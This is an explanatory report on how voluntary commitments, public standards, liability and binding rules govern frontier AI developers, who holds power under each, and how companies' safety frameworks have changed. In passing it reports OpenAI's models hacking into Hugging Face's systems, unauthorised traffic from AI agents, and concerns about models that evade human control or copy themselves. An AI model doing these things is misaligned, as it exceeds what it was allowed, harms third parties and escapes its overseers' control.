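# Regulation, liability and voluntary safety commitments for frontier AI, and who holds power under each

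## Four ways to make a developer keep its AI safe

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Only a few companies, called developers, train such models. The main American developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager of a 2023 white paper, says that creating a frontier model is likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing alone, which keeps most firms out.

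"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers mostly identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI law (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower. Both thresholds are imperfect measures of capability. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can stay under a training threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or letting the model do more computation on each answer once it is in use.

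### Why anyone outside the company has a say

A customer whose AI product fails can complain or switch to another product. Frontier models can also hurt people who never bought them and have no such influence over the developer. Anderljung and colleagues worried about models that could design chemical weapons, exploit flaws in safety-critical software, or evade human control. They also stress that a model can cause harm that neither its developer nor its user intends, because nobody yet knows how to control a model's behaviour reliably.

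In 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI now faces a class action over the breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity months earlier, while executives pressed for faster testing. Part of the harm from a decision made inside OpenAI fell on people outside the company.

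A developer deciding whether to release a model counts all of the expected revenue, but it counts harm to strangers only to the extent that it expects the harm to cost it money or damage its reputation. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality. By the industry's own account, the potential harm is large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

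This leaves open what sort of outside control would help. People outside the company bear the harm, but most of those who understand the model work for the developer. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, found that developers often keep control of key information. Outsiders with poor information may write bad rules. Wildeford's February 2025 essay, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean-energy projects. There is therefore a serious case for leaving some of the work to the developer, and the arrangements below differ largely in how much they leave.

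### The four arrangements

A **voluntary commitment** is a safety promise that a company makes without being legally required to, and that it can usually change or withdraw. The most developed kind is the safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might commit the developer to testing each new model for the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If a model comes too close to having that ability, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards before release, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. Companies use various names for these documents, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier AI framework", which can make them look more different than they are.

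Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, but only twelve had published one when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* also counted at least twelve, more than double the number a year before. A published framework is only a statement of intent. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reporting the update's findings in *Second key update* (2025), says that implementation "can be mixed".

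A **public standard** is a technical or procedural norm that a public body issues or endorses. The usual American example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes how an organisation can identify, assess and manage the risks of its AI systems. No company has to use it, but *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) explains that courts and regulators often turn to voluntary standards when deciding what conduct is reasonable. A company that ignored such a standard may therefore have to justify itself later.

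**Liability** is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The injured party usually enforces it by suing. Under negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful. Neither depends on a statute about AI. Wildeford summarises work by the legal researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who describe three situations in which existing American law might make a developer pay: the developer carelessly builds a model that, for example, creates a destructive computer worm; a model pursues its goals by harmful means; or the developer fails to put in place reasonable safeguards against malicious users.

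A **binding rule** is a legal duty set by a public authority, with a penalty for breaking it. One example, SB 53, was written for frontier models, but older, more general rules also bind AI companies and their customers. When a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 law against robocalls with prerecorded voices. Wildeford reports a $6 million fine for the consultant and $1 million for the company that carried the calls.

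### Five questions that tell them apart

Politicians and companies use these names loosely, so it is safer to ask of any arrangement who writes the norm, who checks compliance, who punishes a breach, whether it acts before or after harm, and whether the company can leave. The first three questions roughly follow the building blocks that Anderljung and colleagues thought any regulation of frontier AI would need: a way to make and update standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. The other two matter because even a norm with all three can act too late to prevent harm, or apply only to companies that choose to accept it.

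Checking and punishing are easy to run together. In June 2026 a White House executive order set up a process through which developers may give the government limited access to a model, for tests of its dangers to national security and cybersecurity, shortly before release. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for American business, objected that a review of this sort is a different thing from accountability, which also needs standards and some way of judging conduct against them. The officials who test the model may learn a great deal. If a developer declines to take part, though, or takes part and ignores what they find, the order's voluntary process gives them no penalty to impose. (The government may have other powers it can reach for, but those are binding rules and need their own answers to the five questions.)

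Lawyers distinguish controls that apply before harm (*ex ante*) from those that apply after it (*ex post*). A duty to test a model before release is ex ante, because a company that doesn't test breaches it even if nobody gets hurt. A damages claim is ex post, because there is usually nothing to claim for until somebody has suffered harm. The distinction is less clear in practice. Liability can change behaviour long before any trial, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Binding rules also often have an ex post part, such as SB 53's duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

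Rules that act before harm occurs (ex ante control) can rest on wrong guesses about where the danger lies. Control imposed after harm can draw on better information, but only once someone has been hurt. Wildeford's example is the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led directly to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Learning from a disaster this way works when the disaster is local, because other dams can then be built better. It does not work if nobody survives, and it works poorly if the harm is too large for any company to compensate the victims. How much weight to put on ex ante control therefore depends a good deal on how likely one thinks very large harms are, and disagreements about regulation often come from different estimates of that likelihood.

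A company can get out of a promise by abandoning it, as Google did in 2025 with its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, or by rewriting the document that contains it. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. A new version is not necessarily weaker, and a framework that was never revised would soon be out of date, but Anthropic makes the revisions and needs nobody else's consent.

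### Three hard cases

**A law can require a company to follow its own framework.** SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework covering ten listed topics, publish it and comply with it. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The developer cannot opt out of having a framework, but it keeps most of the control over the content. It sets the framework's requirements and can lower them later if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

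**A pledge that a government calls "morally binding".** *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump used those words for the AI safety accord he and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire their own outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is therefore voluntary, although a president's signature makes it more embarrassing to break and perhaps riskier, since the government could respond with legislation.

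**A voluntary promise can become enforceable if breaking it deceives customers.** No law makes a developer advertise a particular safeguard. But if a developer advertises one, drops it and lets customers go on believing in it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, may be able to treat the advertisement as deceptive without any law specific to AI. The rule against deception is binding, so the developer can drop the safeguard but can't hide this from customers.

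The reach of the deception rule is uncertain. The enforcement actions that BBB National Programs cites, against DoNotPay and Air AI, concerned unsubstantiated claims about AI products. A safety framework full of "we intend to" is harder for a regulator to challenge than a sales claim. California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem by forbidding a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

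### Why they rarely come alone

SB 53 is usually, and accurately, described as regulation, but it includes elements of all four arrangements. It builds on a voluntary practice. According to the legislature's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The act requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and penalties make the act's requirements binding. The act also leaves duties under other law in place, so an injured person can still sue.

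The arrangements also turn into one another over time. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before American regulators built formal rules on them, and Wildeford regards voluntary commitments on AI as an early stage of the same process. Liability can speed up this process, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will often look at what comparable companies do. Once most developers test for a given danger, one that doesn't risks being found liable, even if it never promised anything. But if common practice helps define reasonable care, developers as a group have some influence over the standard courts will judge them by, and a reason to keep their promises modest.

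A voluntary commitment does not always lead to a law. The September accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time, but Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. A voluntary commitment can make a binding rule easier to pass, but it can also reduce the pressure to pass one, and it is hard to tell from the text alone which will happen. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, but they left open whether liability could substitute for regulation in some settings.

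The table gives the answers for each arrangement in its pure form.

| | Who writes the norm? | Who checks? | Who punishes a breach? | Before or after harm? | Can the company leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary commitment** | The developer, sometimes at a government's urging | The developer, or an auditor it hires | Nobody with legal power; customers, staff and the press may react | Before | Yes |
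| **Public standard** | A public body, often with industry's help | The developer or an outside assessor | Nobody, unless a law, contract or court adopts the standard | Before | Yes, unless a law requires it |
| **Liability** | Courts and legislatures, mostly in general terms | The injured party, then a court | A court, by ordering payment | After, though the prospect of paying can deter earlier | No |
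| **Binding rule** | A legislature or regulator | A public authority, often relying on the developer's reports | A public authority, directly or through a court | Mostly before | No, while the rule applies to it |

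## What it means to hold power over frontier AI

To compare the four arrangements, this report defines power over a frontier model as the ability to change what its developer does with it or who suffers if it does damage. The definition has to cover more than the right to punish, because a public authority with that right may still have little control. If the authority learns of a danger only when the developer reports it, the developer decides much of the outcome by choosing what to report. Someone can also hold power without using it, as when a board could block a release but has never done so.

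### A flaw found a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. Today its testers find that a persistent user with no training can get the model to break into hospital computer networks. The safeguards stop most attempts, and a proper fix would take six weeks. A rival will probably launch a similar model during that time. The testers tell the head of product, who writes a one-page summary for the chief executive. The chief executive may or may not tell the board.

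What happens next depends on who has which of six abilities:

- deciding: choosing whether and how the model goes out;
- knowing: getting the testers' findings in time to act on them, and understanding them;
- stopping: halting the release against the wishes of whoever decided on it;
- demanding an explanation: making the decider give reasons, with some consequence for giving none or bad ones;
- making others bear the cost: settling who pays if an attack shuts a hospital;
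- setting the agenda: determining which dangers the testers look for, what counts as "serious", and which options reach the meeting.

Deciding what a developer builds and stopping a release are separate powers. A regulator with a veto can keep a model off the market but can't make the developer build a safer one. Someone can also know a lot about a model without having either power. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, and the employees it describes know a good deal about models whose release other people will decide.

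Even people inside an AI company can learn of a problem late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, by which time the Hugging Face breach had already happened.

### Conflicts that never happen

The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first appears in open conflict. For example, if testers want to delay a launch and the head of product wants to go ahead, whoever gets their way has the power.

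The second dimension is control of the agenda. If the developer's release form covers biological weapons but not hospital networks, the flaw may never be debated or reach anyone who could act on it. It matters a great deal who writes a safety framework, because the author chooses which findings force a decision.

Power in the third dimension shapes what people want, so that they see nothing to object to. Testers who have come to believe that any delay hands the market to a less careful rival may mark the flaw "acceptable" without any pressure from above. This is very hard to distinguish from honest agreement, and the testers may even be right about the rival. The second dimension is easier to use when comparing legal arrangements, because one can usually find out who wrote the form.

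### When the informed party decides

The board may overrule the chief executive, but it may not know enough to want to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their economic model, a principal (here the board) can always overrule an agent (here the chief executive). The principal learns what the options are really worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal, for fear of choosing something worse. Her expected payoff is

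E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite option, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The agent has real authority in the cases that the middle term covers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the board has a 20% chance of understanding the flaw within the week and the chief executive has a 90% chance. The board then makes its own informed choice in 20% of cases and adopts the chief executive's proposal in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If a month's delay raised the board's chance to 60%, it would adopt the chief executive's proposal in only 36% of cases. In Aghion and Tirole's formal model, too, the principal is more likely to rubber-stamp a decision when it is more urgent.

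In the remaining 8% of the one-week case, neither side understands the flaw, and the model assumes that nothing then happens. But a release with a set date goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, so a flaw that nobody understands is unlikely to stop it. The model also mostly assumes that the agent's favourite option is worth at least something to the principal. Where that option could be disastrous, an uninformed board would do better to refuse it than to approve it. That is an argument for reversing the default, so that an AI model stays unreleased until someone other than its sponsor has understood the test results.

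Real authority can come from sources other than information. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* how OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him, but the company could hardly function without the people who objected.

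Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. The trust can influence a model release through the directors it appoints, but probably not within a week.

### Dependence on goodwill

Now suppose the chief executive is conscientious and postpones the launch, and no hospital comes to harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still see something wrong in the patients' position, because their safety depended on a choice they could not control. For Pettit, people are free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. The absence of such uncontrolled power is called *non-domination*.

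The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with a kindly slave-owner who leaves his slaves alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave becomes freer by learning to please the master. Most people find that absurd. On Pettit's view, the remedy is to reduce the master's power, because making him kinder would leave that power in place. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends this reasoning to companies that make algorithms, arguing that they can have power over people even without interfering with them.

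The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because a slave-owner chooses whom to whip, while a developer that releases a flawed model endangers strangers without targeting anyone in particular. But in both cases, the people at risk have no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes power "arbitrary". On the procedural view, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. On the democratic view, the people affected must control it, directly or indirectly. A published safety framework fails the democratic test. It partly meets the procedural test, but only slightly if the developer can rewrite it at will.

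### Who holds each ability

The table shows how the six abilities apply in the week before the release, and afterward if the model is released and someone is hurt.

| | Voluntary commitment | Public standard | Liability | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decide** | Chief executive, within limits set by the board | Chief executive | Chief executive, with more attention to lawyers and insurers | Chief executive within legal limits, or a regulator where the law requires approval |
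| **Know** | Testers, then managers; outsiders learn what the company shares | The same people, plus any outside assessor | The same people before harm; injured people and courts afterwards | The regulator too, as far as reporting duties reach |
| **Stop** | Chief executive and board; staff and investors by threatening to leave | The same people | Seldom anyone outside before harm, though an insurer can refuse cover | A regulator or court, if the law gives it power to block |
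| **Demand an explanation** | The board | The board, and customers whose contracts require the standard | Courts, at the request of injured people | Regulators and elected officials |
| **Make others bear the cost** | The developer, by leaving losses with the injured | The developer | Courts, by moving losses to the developer and its insurer | Legislatures and regulators, through penalties or compensation rules |
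| **Set the agenda** | The developer | The standards body, often with industry's help | Judges, through earlier cases, and injured people, through the claims they bring | Elected officials and regulators, or the developer if the law lets it write its own framework |

Under a voluntary commitment, the chief executive might consult the developer's safety framework, find that its thresholds don't cover hospital networks, and go ahead with the launch. Even if the thresholds do cover them, the developer can reinterpret or amend the framework. The testers can object or resign. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but at most developers they cannot stop anything.

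In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could learn of the hospital flaw the day the testers found it. But Rosenbacke and colleagues find that Anthropic's plan gives evaluators none of three things that bank supervisors have: pay that is not at the bank's discretion, a known series of increasingly strong warnings and orders, and the power to ultimately freeze a product.

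A public standard mostly affects a company's agenda. If a recognised standard lists attacks on hospitals among the dangers to test for, the head of product can't easily dismiss a finding about them as out of scope. But the standard gives no one outside the company the right to halt the launch.

Liability gives more influence that week to people already inside the company, such as its lawyers, because the testers' memo could later come out in a lawsuit. It brings in nobody new. An insurer may have more influence than a court at this stage if it makes cover conditional on certain tests. The patients gain the ability to demand an explanation and shift the cost to the developer, but only after the harm, and only if they can afford to sue and the developer can afford to pay.

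Binding rules differ greatly. A duty to report incidents doesn't cover a flaw that has hurt nobody, unless the law counts the flaw itself as an incident. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data it was trained on, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. Business customers would have to check the registration, so suspending it would work as an "off-switch". In the example, the government could read about the flaw and cut off the model's business customers, even if the release had not needed its approval.

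The power to stop an activity is worth little if its holder never uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had wide powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never took the most drastic step before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### A 2026 rating of company commitments

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six oversight arrangements, five for AI and one for nuclear material. They include American medical-device regulation, the EU's AI Act, the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models) and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The paper rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria from a companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). The voluntary commitments do worst. They fail on legitimacy, accountability,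 non-domination and resilience (whether anything takes over when one safeguard breaks), and are strained on corrigibility (whether anyone can correct or halt the system) and subsidiarity (whether authority sits at the right level of government).

Private self-government fails on legitimacy almost by definition, so the failing mark is less informative than it seems. Rost asks whether an arrangement justifies its decisions publicly, in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. But the description of "failing" refers to private decision-makers without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. A developer could therefore publish excellent reasons for postponing its launch and still fail.

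Rost divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what the company does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds none of them working, and notes that no outside body could object when Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025. This is a fair description of pledges on their own, but SB 53 now makes large developers' frameworks enforceable in California. Rost's category "strained", which covers cases where information is self-reported and enforcement is limited, seems to fit those developers better. Rost treats SB 53 as a reporting law and does not consider that it makes the frameworks enforceable.

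The non-domination mark is the best supported. Rost asks whether affected people can effectively challenge decisions, and the hospital patients have no way to challenge a release under a voluntary commitment. Public control does not guarantee them a way to do so either. None of the six arrangements gets "strong" on this criterion, and the EU's AI Act gets only "strained".

The corrigibility ratings are stranger. Rost rates the UK institute "failing" because it cannot block a release, but rates the companies only "strained" because they can correct their own models. Yet the institute tests models from such companies, which can still correct those models during government testing. Rost's question is about *external* mechanisms, which would put both at "failing", and Rost concedes that a reviewer could argue for this.

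Rost alone assigned the marks, and also devised the criteria and runs an institute that studies this kind of governance. Rost acknowledges that another analyst might mark borderline cases differently, and that six cases cannot show whether company commitments score badly because they are voluntary or because the models are so capable. The ratings are more useful as a list of questions to ask about an arrangement than as a measurement.

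### Better outcomes, or more control?

A company that nobody can overrule might still make better decisions than an accountable public body. The case for leaving decisions to the developer, as Wang (2026) sets it out in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, is that it knows its models best, sees dangers earliest and can act before a dangerous capability spreads. Wang also warns of "authority without consequence", because the developer does not bear the full consequences of each use and often doesn't know its circumstances. Wang would therefore give the final say over particular uses to the organisation deploying the model. But Wang accepts strong authority for developers over the release of frontier capabilities, so this reply leaves the objection mostly unanswered in the case of the hospital flaw.

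Aghion and Tirole's model strengthens the objection. In it, agents who expect their superiors to overrule them put less effort into gathering information. If their aims differ enough from their superiors', they also share less of what they know. A clumsy regulator with a veto could therefore lead developers to look less hard for flaws and disclose fewer of them. It might also block useful AI models over trivial faults while missing serious ones.

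Pettit's theory can't settle this alone because freedom from domination is one good among others and may conflict with them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The patients might reasonably accept some dependence on a careful developer in exchange for fewer attacks on hospitals. How good that bargain is depends on whether the developer stays careful when a rival is about to launch, and on how incompetent a public regulator would be. An incompetent regulator can at least be replaced through politics, though perhaps not before the damage is done.

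The other objection is that moving power from companies to a government does not necessarily disperse it. Republican philosophers worry about domination by the state as much as by private parties. An official with Hadfield's off-switch could use it to protect hospitals, or to punish a company whose model embarrassed the president. Regulation may also serve the largest developers. If one agency knows about the flaw, sets the agenda, can stop the release and answers only to the president, the patients are still dominated, now by the state instead of a company.

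The usual republican remedies are public reasons for each decision, an impartial body to hear appeals, and a real chance for the people affected to object. In the hospital case, that could mean testers who may report to a regulator, a regulator that can suspend the model, a court that can reverse the suspension, and patients who can sue. Dividing these abilities makes it harder for any one holder to abuse them. It also takes time, which is scarce a week before release. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent with several superiors can sometimes play them off against each other.

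## What AI companies promised and what they did

### The case for letting companies go first

A company can adopt a safety rule faster than a legislature can pass one. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, two years before California required large developers to have one. The people who write a framework also work with the models every day and can correct a rule that turns out badly.

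The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records one such correction. Anthropic originally ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests at least every three months, but found that this took up time its teams could have spent designing better tests. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power. If a statute had required testing every three months, Anthropic would have had to follow that schedule until the legislature changed the law. However, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the tests improved, and testing half as often is also cheaper.

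A framework can also push a company to build safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it said the earlier versions had led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without its policy, so its account calls for some caution. The spread of frameworks to rivals and into law is better evidence, because it is public and doesn't depend on Anthropic's account.

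Wildeford thinks lawmakers need trial runs of this kind because it is hard to know whether a rule will work or backfire. Wildeford cites driverless cars, which were arguably safer than human drivers by early 2025 but faced standards strict enough to slow their introduction. If they were safer, the delay has led to avoidable deaths. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) mention two further advantages in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Companies can try different ways of reaching the same goal, and they can aim at something other than minimising their legal risk.

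This case assumes that companies mostly keep their promises, or change them only for good reasons.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the September text only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best existing model. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House created no way to check whether they did.

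Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, which had had only five months, came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

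| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour, using both staff and outsiders | 35% |
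| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues score the commitment to protect weights lowest of all the commitments, at 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The figures differ because the abstract and results are inconsistent about whether the software company Palantir earned any points.

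The top score of 92% is generous. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models but still received full marks for them, which gave each company four points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total. Some other high marks were also easy to get. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments.

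Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69%) than those that signed in September (45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the difference reflects what kind of company signs early, and is weak evidence about whether signing changes what a company does.

#### What public disclosure can and cannot measure

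A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies sometimes have good reasons for silence. A detailed description of how a company guards its weights could help a thief, so disclosure is the worst guide to conduct on weight security, the weakest area in the table. But secrecy is unlikely to explain all the low scores, because for each question about weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

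The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment, because the commitments did not define how much was enough.

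The 53% is therefore best read as the share of promised conduct that an outsider could confirm. The companies may have kept a larger or smaller share of their promises.

### From Seoul to the companies' own frameworks

The promise to publish safety frameworks was one of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, which covered risk management, accountability and transparency. The signatories were a more international group than in 2023, and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 released their frameworks around the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Wildeford.

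In 2023 the White House gave every company essentially the same list of commitments. After the Seoul summit, each company set its own limits in a separate document, so the history of these promises consists largely of companies revising those documents.

#### Anthropic

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That summary makes no exception based on what competitors do.

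Anthropic had already adjusted the details several times. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently would lead to more testing but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. It said the level of ability it had first considered did not require them. The same revision also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research.

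In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The argument is plausible, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it in the same month it first applied the standard.

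The largest change came with version 3 in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that it dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
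- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. They also don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation many people worry about most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

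Anthropic says it eased its safety restrictions partly because, if one developer stops and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that a company may not be able to achieve the strongest security it had envisaged without government help, and that the American government has shown little interest in safety rules.

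Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they are harmless. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on a capability threshold, including one written by a government.

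Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop, and in exchange it promises to tell outsiders more. It now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes safety goals and will grade itself against them. It calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

#### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to its page *Frontier safety*. The latest, from April 2026, is stricter because it adds an earlier set of warning levels and raises the level of security required against misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) says the warning levels will help it find less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains that the new security level adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state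 groups. Anthropic's 2025 revision, by contrast, reduced the protection required against insiders.

Google has nevertheless effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework, according to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by outside experts. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

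One of the institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements in response to what competitors do. The reasoning is presumably similar to Anthropic's, that a safeguard gives the public little protection if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model without it. Another reviewer objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute also reports that Meta has weakened its commitment to pause.

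Four of the leading developers have made it easier to continue past a limit they had set for themselves. Over the same period, their frameworks have become more detailed and, in places, stricter about testing and security. Counting the clauses each company tightened or loosened would give too little weight to the promise to stop at a limit, which matters much more than most of the others.

### A broader scoring in 2026

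The institute's July 2026 index is the most recent broad assessment of the companies' conduct. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades measure something different from the 53%, so they don't update it. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had done particular things they had promised, whereas the institute's reviewers judged how good the companies' safety practices were, promised or not. A company that promised little could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

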